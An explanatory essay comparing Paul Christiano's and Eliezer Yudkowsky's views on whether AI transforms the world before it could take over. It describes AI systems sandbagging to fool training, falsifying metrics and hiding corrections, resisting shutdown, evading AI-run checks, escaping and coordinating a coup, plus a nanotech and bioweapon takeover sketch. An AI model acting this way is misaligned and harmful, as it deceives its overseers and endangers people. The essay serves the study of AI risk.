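# Would AI transform the world before it could take over? Paul Christiano's claim and the dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky

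## What did Christiano claim?

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, think it could end human control of the world. They disagree about what the world would look like shortly before that happened. Christiano expects weaker AI to have already changed the world radically, whereas Yudkowsky has argued that things could look fairly normal until a single system kills everyone.

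Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to far exceeding human ability. A takeover happens when AI systems permanently remove humanity's control over its future, whether or not they kill anyone. Much of the confusion about Christiano's view comes from mixing up takeoff and takeover. A takeoff could last for years and still end in a takeover that takes an afternoon.

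Christiano trained in learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn from data. After his doctorate in 2017 he went to OpenAI, where he eventually led the team working on language model alignment, which means making the models pursue what their developers intend. He had moved to the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected an AI revolution to take decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected it to be extremely fast. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander (2022) wrote that Christiano had since inherited Hanson's "gradualist torch".

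### The claim in 2018

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that takeoff would probably be slow. He defined slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If takeoff is slow in this sense, he wrote, then long before any catastrophe it will be "quite obvious" that AI is about to transform the world. Researchers would get some time to try out approaches to safety, and policymakers some time to understand and react. But he warned that all this would take only a few years, and that people could easily "drop the ball" unless they prepared in advance.

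The claim in the passage is conditional, beginning with "if". Christiano thought a slow takeoff likely, but Alexander learned from talking to him that he still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, so he was not promising that AI would transform the world before it became dangerous.

Christiano imagined powerful AI arriving "in a world where crazy stuff is already happening". He was arguing against people who, as he saw it, imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to dominate the world.

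Christiano was more specific about what he meant by "crazy" when he and Yudkowsky argued over the essay in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He meant things like Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip manufacturing growing enough to bid up the price of everything that goes into it, and AI companies being valued so highly that a significant fraction of world output goes into AI research and development. He estimated that spending at the time was something like $10 billion a year on AI research and around $100 billion on hardware research, and he was betting that spending would reach trillions.

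This is a narrower picture than the word "transformed" suggests. Christiano did not expect steel production to rise in such a world, since the new capacity would go into computers. Nor did he think that wide adoption had to involve many people: Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would make up 10% to 20%. Someone who worked in neither technology nor finance could live through the early part of this and notice rather little. (He did also predict much wider adoption than Yudkowsky did.)

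In the same chat, Yudkowsky said he expected that growth "stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". He also objected to Christiano's description of the slow view as the one on which AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to come at a later date. His objection to the wording was fair, because Christiano's "sooner" means sooner relative to superintelligence. Christiano's claim is about the order of events and doesn't specify their dates. His own timelines were not especially short. He told Filan he put the chance of AI being able to do most of what humans do, but much faster, at 5% to 10% within ten years, about 25% within twenty and about 50% within forty.

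### The 2022 version

The best-known statement of the claim comes from a broader argument about the danger of AGI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (June 2022) listed his reasons for thinking that AGI would kill everyone on anything like the current path. He argued that a sufficiently capable system could gain overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure, for instance by having a few molecules mixed in a beaker and building nanotechnology from there. Developers would therefore have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. Whoever succeeded would then have to use their AI for a "pivotal act", a single action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous system.

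In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) replied the same month with 19 numbered agreements and 27 disagreements. He warns that he mostly states the disagreements without arguing for them. In disagreement 2, he grants that if someone were "magically given" an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it, that single failure would quickly lead to doom. But he thinks the real world is very unlikely to go that way. By the time any AI can decisively overpower humans with nanotechnology, he writes, other AI systems will either "kill humans in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research and development.

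Because of the word "either", the sentence taken alone does not commit Christiano to a transformed world before the first lethal AI. It would also be true if a cruder AI, without nanotechnology, killed everyone by some more ordinary method before AI had transformed the world. The sentence rules out an AI with nanotechnology arriving before one of these has happened.

The list supports Christiano's stronger 2018 claim only when other disagreements are included. In disagreement 7, Christiano says that Yudkowsky is probably wrong about how useful AI will become, including for alignment research, before it is catastrophically dangerous. In disagreement 22, he adds that high speed and low cost should let AI systems transform the world well before they understand most of it better than people do. If both points are right, even an unintelligent AI that could kill everyone would come after useful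 AI systems that had already transformed the world.

### Three claims that readers merge

At least three separate ideas travel under the name of Christiano's gradualism:

- Weaker AI radically changes the world before any AI can take it over.
- The danger need not come from one system far ahead of all the others.
- The takeover itself, once it begins, is slow.

None of these implies the others. For example, people could lose control overnight in an economy full of powerful AI, or a single leading system could take power gradually over a decade in a world that had changed very little.

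Christiano's 2018 essay argues that weaker AI will change the world first, and he has kept to that view. He has also consistently doubted that the danger must come from a single leading system. In his 2021 chat with Yudkowsky, he said that any prototype able to end the world would have had predecessors capable of "practically the same thing". If one system can improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could do it in a month, and the explosion would have started with that earlier system. This is hardly reassuring, because the disaster would come sooner, but it leaves little room for a machine far more capable than everything else on the planet.

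Christiano (2023) made the point more concretely in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. In the route to catastrophe he considered most likely, AI systems already run factories and data centres, write the large majority of all code, make most trades and would fight any war. Then many of them fail together. He thought it possible, but less likely, that a single AI would scheme to outmanoeuvre a world still run by humans.

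Christiano thinks the takeover itself could still be sudden. In agreement 7 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe looks like an abrupt "coup", in which AI systems permanently disempower humans "with little opportunity for resistance". He complains that people keep reducing this risk to more boring stories. He also anticipates the objection that a coup would have to wait until armies had handed their weapons over to machines. He says that handing them over might well speed up a coup, but he puts the time between a world where AI is "only involved in R&D" and one with killer robots everywhere at less than a year.

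In agreement 8, Christiano says he thinks most people wildly overestimate how long AI will take to go from a "large impact on the world" to an "unrecognizably transformed world". He expects this to take years, and sees "a real chance that it's months". His slow takeoff is therefore slow only compared with the even faster one that some people expect. In the interview with Filan, he guessed that AI would take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month.

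Agreement 8 also limits how much Christiano's claim matters. The claim that the world changes first is interesting largely because change gives people time to notice and respond. They might do so if the change takes four years, but if it takes four months, the claim could be true and make very little difference to anyone living through it.

### Where the "gradual takeover" summary came from

Readers often mistakenly conclude that Christiano predicts a gradual takeover, though he has given them some reason to think so.

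The main source is probably *What failure looks like*, an essay from March 2019. Christiano (2019) thought failure would probably not look like the stereotyped catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over humanity. The first half of the essay describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe", which he called going out with a whimper. In it, society hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, and human intentions gradually lose all influence over what happens.

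The second half of the essay describes "going out with a bang". In this scenario, training has produced systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as doing so benefits them. It stops benefiting them once society can no longer recover from many of them failing at the same time. Christiano describes a "rapid phase transition", probably set off by a war, a cyberattack or some other shock, after which humans have totally lost control. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* recalled that the wording of Christiano's original draft had led journalists to conclude that a sudden or violent takeover was relatively unlikely.

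His interview with Filan is harder to explain away. Christiano said his "default visualization" of failure was that humans would not push back much and the world would "gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to a very rich person who keeps giving subordinates instructions that never quite get carried out. If people did resist, he expected something more like an outbreak of violent conflict.

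In 2021 Christiano's default expectation was a slow loss of control, and in 2022 he gave an abrupt coup a good chance. The two statements are compatible, since a default can leave plenty of probability for other outcomes and he gave no number for either. I think they are little evidence that he changed his mind.

Christiano has consistently predicted gradual change before a takeover. He has not committed to a speed for the takeover itself, and he gives real weight to a sudden one.

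A commenter on the 2022 post made the same mistake, at first thinking that Christiano was making "very gradualist assumptions all around". After an exchange with him, the commenter understood him to expect a fairly long wait before AI had a large impact, followed by rapid change from there to an unrecognisable world.

### What the two agree on

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on a great deal apart from whether AI would transform the world before it could take over. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He thinks this is much more likely than humanity destroying itself with physical technologies. He expects no strong barrier to AI progress around the human level, and thinks AI could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing a large majority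 of it within a few years. He also sees "very little chance" that humanity would keep meaningful control over its future if incredibly powerful unaligned AI were running on a server farm somewhere.

Christiano also accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he thinks experiments and failures before that point can teach us something about how to do it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree much more about how likely alignment is to fail. Christiano told Filan that the risk of failure makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, and that a complete failure would destroy close to all of its value. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky treats getting any real chance of survivors as the hard part of the problem. Someone could share Christiano's view of what the world will look like before AI could take over and still be as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about the outcome.

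In the 2018 essay, Christiano wrote that the transformation would be "quite obvious", and that everyone would probably be "freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived. But in agreement 2 of the 2022 list, he says there will probably be no strong consensus that AI is catastrophically risky until it already poses a meaningful existential risk each year. Both can be true, because people may see that AI is remaking the economy and still disagree about whether it could take over. But this makes the 2018 prediction somewhat less reassuring.

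## Would weaker AI change the world first?

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. He thinks this weaker AI would transform the world before the better one arrived, because it would bring almost as much economic growth and military power.

The argument depends on the second step, which isn't true of technology in general. A bridge that is 95% complete, for example, is not much use. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano identified this step as the source of the disagreement. He thought his opponents believed that something makes weak AI systems radically less useful than strong ones, and said he didn't really understand their view.

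Christiano expects weak systems to be useful mainly because developers will be trying to make them useful. Technologies tend to improve steadily in the ways their makers aim at and pay for, and erratically in other ways. If some ingredient made AI far more useful, developers would accept slow or expensive systems to get it early, so it would first appear in a weak form.

Christiano makes the same point about investment. If someone can raise a certain sum to train an AGI that could take over the world, he argues, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone else to raise half as much and train an AGI that could merely transform the world, because they would get six months of "absurd profits".

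In disagreement 3 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that these earlier abilities would also be visible. Yudkowsky often imagines AI systems that hold back their best work while they wait for a chance to cause trouble. But developers train AI with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model to improve its score. If developers reward impressive work, a model that holds back scores worse than an equally able one that doesn't, so the adjustments push it towards showing what it can do. Christiano concludes that by the time an AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, earlier ones will have done something only slightly less impressive.

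This works only for tasks that developers score. It also doesn't help with a model that performs as well as it can while hiding its goals, because that model gets top scores. But Christiano's claim about the state of the world requires only that the models' abilities be visible, so he can accept that useful, visible systems might later carry out an abrupt coup.

### The doubling test

Christiano's test for slow takeoff is based on how quickly world output doubles. Output doubles in four years if it grows about 19% a year, and in one year if it grows 100%. At 4.3% a year, doubling takes about 16 years.

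The essay requires a "complete" four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, which most naturally means that the four years end before the one year begins. This makes the test stricter than it looks. Suppose growth runs at 3%, 10%, 20% and 40% in successive years and then reaches 100%. Output grows by a factor of 1.9 over the first four years, just short of doubling, so this counts as a fast takeoff even though 40% growth in the fourth year would already be far from normal.

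The world could also pass the test for reasons that have little to do with the danger. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined someone using a crude language model on Twitter to persuade rich countries to open their borders and allow more housing. World output might then double in four years, but his response to this scenario was "FINE. SO WHAT", since real AGI would still arrive afterwards and kill everyone.

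The test is therefore a rough guide to Christiano's claim. A failed test would be evidence against his forecast of slow takeoff, but it wouldn't show that the world had looked normal.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky commented on the 2018 essay almost line by line, and he and Christiano published the comments together with the argument that followed. He mainly objects that a precursor with 95% of a technology may have less than 10% of its impact. He says that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

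Christiano had already addressed the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans in the essay. Evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science or build spacecraft, so the sudden appearance of those abilities is weak evidence about what happens when engineers pursue them directly. Yudkowsky replied that the jump is still evidence about which designs are possible. He argued that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee's brain produced something that could master a huge range of new subjects, and that AI developers might stumble on a similar change, whatever they were aiming at.

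I think Christiano has the stronger case that weaker AI would change the world first, partly because Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a "weirdly shallow" generality. He said it covered many subjects but was stupider than a chimpanzee in important ways. A useful but not yet dangerous AI would need just that kind of shallow breadth. Yudkowsky said he couldn't rule out such a system having huge effects, but he didn't see why that would save anyone.

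Yudkowsky's objection about regulation is stronger. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. Laws that stop people from building houses will also stop AIs from building them. He expected growth to stay near its trend until some AI could act without anyone's permission.

The essay answers that weak AI takes a long time to deploy, powerful AI will take very little, and the systems in between will take an intermediate time. This doesn't really address the point, because a regulator's delay need not shrink as the product improves. Christiano's picture of a world going crazy holds up better, since it consisted largely of spending on AI research and computers, which need fewer permits than vaccines do. But he conceded in the chat that he thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people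 refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI's behaviour might change suddenly even if its ability to hide improves smoothly, because its incentives change. An AI would hold back if it expected to hide only 95% of what it was doing, because it wouldn't want to get caught, but it would act once it was certain of hiding everything.

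That is a good argument for a sudden takeover. But it threatens Christiano's claim about how the world would change beforehand only if the AI also hides how useful it is, and disagreement 3 gives a reason to doubt that it could. In Yudkowsky's account, however, humans do some of the hiding too. A company whose AI could almost design nanotechnology might keep quiet to avoid unwelcome attention. Gradient descent doesn't push the company to reveal what its AI can do, though competitors and investors might.

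### The nuclear pile

Christiano wrote that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to a nuclear pile, an early form of reactor. A neutron in a pile can split an atom and release more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each one produces in the next generation. Yudkowsky pointed out that factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost the same, but the reaction dies out at the first and grows at the second.

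At 0.999, one starting neutron leads to a total of 1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000 neutrons before the reaction dies out. At 1.001, each generation is slightly larger than the last, so the number of neutrons doubles about every 700 generations and the total grows without limit. If AI self-improvement works like this, the mediocre stage might come only a month, or even an hour, before the explosive one.

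Christiano replied that AI won't start from a single neutron, because human researchers are already improving AI at some measurable speed. An AI doing the same work overtakes them when it becomes roughly as fast as they are, so progress at that point should have a doubling time of about a year. He asked why AI would overtake humans only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. Yudkowsky didn't accept that anyone could measure such a speed, and asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been "exactly as fast" as evolution.

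In the pile analogy, human researchers are like an outside source that keeps adding neutrons. Their contribution is multiplied by 1/(1 − k), where k is the multiplication factor. At k = 0.5, AI doubles the output of the whole research effort, and at k = 0.9 it raises it tenfold. AI can therefore be useful well below the threshold of k = 1, and the dispute is then about how long developers take to get from 0.5 to 1.

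Christiano guessed that once AI had made the whole field twice as fast, doubling its speed again might take another six months, then three months, and so on. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, all the remaining doublings would fit into a year. A year is much longer than Yudkowsky's hour, but it leaves little time for the world economy to double over four years unless growth has already sped up.

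### Estimating the length of the gap

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is the most detailed attempt to quantify this. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could do all of them.

His model uses "effective compute", which combines the computing used in a training run with the quality of the algorithms. Davidson guessed that reaching 100% of tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as reaching 20%. He expected the amount used in training to grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and perhaps a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take nearly six years at fivefold growth and two years at a hundredfold. His median estimate was about three years, with a 25% chance of less than one.

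The model is now outdated, but Davidson's distinction between what AI could do and what people had actually let it do is still useful. He thought that spreading well-aligned AI from 20% to more than 95% of the economy might take about ten years, even if its abilities grew over the same range in three. He also estimated a roughly 15% chance that AI would be contributing less than $3 trillion a year when it first became able to disempower humanity. In that case, the world could look much more like the one Yudkowsky expects than the one Christiano expects.

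### Could a different kind of AI skip the queue?

Davidson assumed that abilities rise continuously with effective compute. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that the dangerous systems will come from a different kind of AI. He doesn't expect large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, ever to reach superintelligence. He thinks they lack a fairly simple core of intelligence that the human brain's learning algorithm has, and that somebody will eventually discover it.

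Byrnes argued that until this new approach was nearly finished, it would do nothing that existing AI couldn't do better. He guessed that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. It might need no more hardware than a gaming computer. Language models could by then be as important as the internet, but he thought we could learn almost nothing from that about what would come next.

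Christiano had answered this line of thought before Byrnes set it out at length. In 2021 he wrote that a new technology usually starts out worse than the one it replaces, and that when the field is large and valuable, people notice the new technology and invest heavily in it well before it pulls ahead. In a 2023 exchange with Byrnes, he said that if language models did transform the world first, he would care much less about what Byrnes called AGI. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff also has to predict that earlier systems won't change the world that much.

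Christiano also proposed using AI revenue as evidence about whether takeoff will be fast or slow. Suppose that fast takeoff means AI earns somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year before growth explodes, with each tenfold step equally likely. If revenue reaches $1 billion without such an explosion, it has passed two of the six steps. That rules out a third of the possibilities and should shift the odds towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion the factor is 3.

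Byrnes objected that he had never made this prediction. He said his belief about a future kind of AI implied nothing about the revenue of the present kind, just as you can't derive the half-life of tritium from the conservation of energy. He is right that Christiano invented the probabilities for him. But low revenue from language models doesn't support a theory that is compatible with any amount of revenue. And in 2023, Byrnes did mostly expect language models to level off at a point where they assisted clever people without replacing them.

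### What had happened by the end of 2026

Recent results in mathematics seem to count against that expectation. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of how a great prize can go unclaimed for decades. An AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026. Byrnes could still be right that another kind of AI will overtake language models, but language models now seem quite capable of helping to find that other kind.

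The proofs support Christiano's view that AI would do major intellectual work before it could take over. They fit less well with his view that AI would improve slowly through the human range. Going from a record of four problems in a year to 32 in six months is the kind of sharp jump in ability that Yudkowsky had expected. But nobody needs a licence to publish a proof, so we can't learn much from mathematics about the regulatory barriers he had in mind.

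OpenAI's figures on its own research bear more directly on the nuclear pile analogy. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

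This is what AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would look like, and it has lasted for months, so an hour-long mediocre stage now seems very unlikely. But the success rate doubled in seven months, and nobody knows where Yudkowsky's threshold lies, if there is one. Months of mediocre performance don't prove that AI would improve gradually after crossing it.

Spending has also moved towards the crazy world that Christiano described in 2021, which Yudkowsky said at the time sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Google and its largest rivals together now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres and chips for AI. Not all of this is for AI research, and it falls short of trillions a year, but it is far more than they spent in 2018.

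In the wider economy, AI has not yet made the average worker much more productive, though companies are spending heavily to build it. The United States grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after an upward revision that partly reflected investment in AI (Axios, November 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). But output per hour in American businesses outside farming was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years (Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*).

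Both Yudkowsky and Christiano would have predicted ordinary growth at this point, so the figure is little evidence for one view over the other. Yudkowsky predicted growth of about 5% until the end, and Christiano expected AI to have a large effect on total output only fairly close to the explosive stage. The figure does show that the four-year doubling has not begun, at least in America. It also fits Yudkowsky's point that impressive technology can take a long time to spread through the rest of the economy.

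### The Olympiad bet and Christiano's odds

Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on one bet about AI progress. They bet on whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading maths contest for school students, would perform at gold-medal level. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

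Yudkowsky deserves some credit for this, but not much, because both men thought the result unlikely and he gave it only about twice the probability that Christiano did. The result also shows how fast AI improved at mathematics, not whether useful AI will arrive before dangerous AI.

Fast progress makes Christiano's doubling test harder to pass, because it leaves less time for each generation of AI to spread. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander expects superhuman AI to arrive before AI of roughly human ability has finished spreading through the economy. If he is right, there may be no four-year period in which output doubles first.

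Christiano's odds have moved in this direction. In 2021 he gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance. In 2026 a LessWrong commenter who had spoken to him a few days earlier wrote that he now thought a slow takeoff only 40% likely. This report is second-hand, and the other 60% may include futures in which output never doubles in a year. Even so, Christiano, who made the best-known case for slow takeoff, apparently no longer thinks it more likely than not by his own definition.

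That doesn't mean Christiano now agrees with Yudkowsky. In 2021 he separately put the chance of the "crazier world" that Yudkowsky imagines at 10% to 20%, well below his figure for fast takeoff in general. The commenter reported no change to that estimate.

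## How would a takeover happen in each picture?

Yudkowsky's takeover scenarios tend to end with molecular machines. In *AGI Ruin*, he describes an AI that gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a crude nanofactory, which builds what Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. The machines spread around the world on the jet stream, enter people's bloodstreams and, when a timer runs out, kill everyone at once.

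Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a superior mind could do, not as a prediction of the method an AI would use. He thinks a mind much more capable than his would find a plan at least this good. He chose nanotechnology because people had already worked out in some detail what it could physically achieve.

The plan matters to his dispute with Christiano because it could start in a world much like the present one. An AI could carry it out without robots, automated armies or an economy that depended on AI. But the plan works as a lower bound only if it is achievable. If no one, however clever, can build these machines, Yudkowsky needs another plan that is just as fast and hard to see coming.

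### Can anyone build diamondoid bacteria?

Yudkowsky begins his case for these machines with the weakness of living tissue. He argues that flesh is weaker than diamond because something like static cling holds its molecules together at their weakest joints. Evolution can't easily fix this, since each small change has to be useful by itself, whereas an engineer can change several parts at once. His example is the freely rotating wheel, which he says evolution is known to have invented only three times.

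In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* (2023), the blogger bhauth replied that evolution has produced many more rotating proteins than that, including some that unwind DNA. The more serious objection is about chemistry. Each carbon atom inside a diamond bonds to four others. Enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in cells, routinely join carbon atoms, but many of these reactions briefly form a double bond. A carbon atom already held in place by three neighbours can't form one. Attaching the fourth takes much more reactive ingredients, and bhauth argues that making them requires extreme conditions that no microscopic machine could contain. A commenter who had expected enzymes to manage it conceded that it would be very hard, but still saw a few possible routes, all with problems.

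Laboratory work on diamond has been discouraging too. In the early 2000s, a group of researchers set out to build diamond structures by placing atoms mechanically, and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. The one experimental team that joined them, at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond, got a few blurry images of its surface and switched to silicon. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

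This doesn't prove that a superintelligence would fail, since the human effort was small and a different material might work. Yudkowsky has said that he now mostly talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" makes people worry that nobody knows how to assemble diamond. The new term is easier to defend but much vaguer, because every living bacterium is full of covalent bonds.

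He also points out that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he hears this less since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, made such good predictions. That is a fair point about critics, but AlphaFold fits the way Christiano expects nanotechnology to develop. It was a harmless, specialised AI that advanced biology in public, years before any AI could take over.

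Secrecy may be a bigger problem for the nanotech strike than chemistry. An AI that can't work out in advance which designs will succeed has to run experiments. If it relies on people in laboratories, it must work at their speed, and some of them may start to wonder what they are making. If it builds an automated laboratory, somebody may notice the laboratory. A superintelligence would probably need far fewer experiments than human scientists do, but nobody knows how many fewer, and the strike works only if the experiments are few enough to go unnoticed.

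### What survives without nanotechnology

In Yudkowsky's story, the AI uses nanotechnology both to kill everyone and to carry on without them. An engineered disease might be enough to kill everyone, but carrying on without humans is harder. A commenter on bhauth's post pointed out that a competent AI wouldn't openly turn on humans while it still needed them to keep its computers running, and that making AI chips currently takes a global economy.

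The same commenter thought the case for AI takeover didn't need nanotechnology. An AI could wait until semi-autonomous robots were common in homes and factories, then hack them and attack. That seems right, but it differs from Yudkowsky's scenario because the world would change visibly before the takeover, whether the AI waited for people to build the robots or built them itself.

If nanotechnology is impossible, that only slightly weakens Yudkowsky's claim that a superior AI would win, but it more seriously weakens his claim that the world could look normal until everyone dies. The second claim would be stronger if engineered organisms could do the work he expects nanomachines to do.

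### "More boring ways"

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replied that before any AI could win with nanotechnology, other AIs would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research. Advanced research would make the strike harder because people might already have nanotechnology and some defence against it. He added that aligned AI systems could use up the "free energy" that an unaligned one would otherwise use to grow explosively.

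Christiano gave an example of this in a 2018 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He said the developer of a human-level AI couldn't send it out to take over every computer on the internet, because "much dumber AIs" would already have taken over all the easy ones.

This is a good argument against a takeover that relies on obvious weaknesses. It is weaker against one that relies on flaws only the best AI can find, so it depends on Christiano's view that the leading system won't be far ahead of the rest. It also isn't very comforting, since somebody, or some AI, would control all those hacked computers.

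Christiano doesn't explain in the 2022 post what the boring ways are, but his earlier interview with Filan suggests an answer. He imagined a world with perhaps 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI systems of roughly human ability. He thought AI would be running most of the militaries that mattered unless people were very careful.

He explained how such systems might go wrong using an AI that manages warehouses. Its developers train it on figures showing how well deliveries are going, and it discovers that it can score well by falsifying them. Somebody eventually notices, so the next round of training teaches it that falsifying the figures was bad. The AI might then conclude that it should concentrate on deliveries, or that if it ever falsifies the figures again, it must make sure no correction gets back to the data centre, since both conclusions fit everything it has seen.

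People would struggle to tell which lesson an AI had learned, because they would be relying on other AIs to check, and those AIs would also have been trained to earn good reviews. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano compares such checks to an immune system, which works only while it is more sophisticated than what it is meant to catch. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the checking has to be automated, and the systems that do it come under the same pressure to seek influence.

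Small failures would come first. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources when someone tried to shut it down. Society could recover from such failures one at a time, but eventually it would depend on AI too heavily to recover from many at once.

The AI systems could turn on people together without conspiring, just as depositors can start a bank run without agreeing to, because each wants to get their money out before the others do. But the AIs, like the depositors, have to get the timing right. A system that defects too early gets shut down, and one that reports the others might be rewarded for it. A shock such as a war would help by giving them all the same signal.

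Christiano also describes a version without much destruction. Military leaders issue an order one day and find that their machines ignore it. They panic and try to respond, but the response has to go through the same machines, and by then it may be too late.

All of this assumes that people are already using AI across the economy. Christiano says in the same essay that if takeoff is fast enough, he expects something closer to the stereotype of one AI surprising its creators, with the same basic problems occurring inside a single laboratory. If he now thinks a slow takeoff is only 40% likely, that caveat matters much more than it did in 2019.

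### Two scenarios from 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told a less exotic story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which runs as one mind on 200,000 chips. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book's story with AI in Context's video version, quotes a passage in which Sable spends sixteen hours thinking about maths problems. If each step of that thinking were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think as much.

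Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but chooses not to, because a proof would attract attention. It solves some easier problems instead, in a way designed to make gradient descent strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep. This is an answer of sorts to Christiano's argument that training selects against AIs that hold back, since Sable accepts a lower score and uses training to protect itself. In reality, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, so at least one capable system didn't hide that ability.

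Sable then escapes, spreads in secret and tampers with the smaller models that Galvanic makes from it. It builds a specialised AI for biomedicine and releases an engineered disease that comes in several waves. Much more powerful technology arrives only later. An engineered disease is arguably one of Christiano's "more boring ways", and the story is consistent with his sentence about nanotechnology. But it conflicts with his broader claim, because Sable does all this before weaker AI has transformed the world.

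Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others in April 2025. In their scenario, a company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027, and its researchers find evidence that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. In the worse of the two endings, a committee of company and government officials votes to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor wins people's trust, oversees a huge expansion of robot factories and makes a deal with a rival Chinese AI. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

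| | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | *AI 2027*, worse ending |
|---|---|---|
| World beforehand | Much like 2025 | AI research automated by late 2027; robot economy by 2030 |
| AIs acting | One, with copies and specialised helpers | Many copies of one company's model, later joined by a Chinese rival |
| Length of the seizure | Secret expansion, then a disease in several waves | Nearly three years from the committee's vote to the killing, which takes hours |
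| What people notice | The disease, but not who made it | A leaked warning in 2027, then an economic boom |

Whether *AI 2027* supports Christiano depends on when the takeover begins. The economy is unrecognisable by the time people die, which seems to fit his view. But most of that change comes after the vote, when humans have already lost their best chance to keep control. In the autumn of 2027, AI has transformed research inside one company, while life elsewhere is still fairly familiar. If the takeover begins when Agent-4 gets to choose its successor, the world beforehand is much closer to the one Yudkowsky describes.

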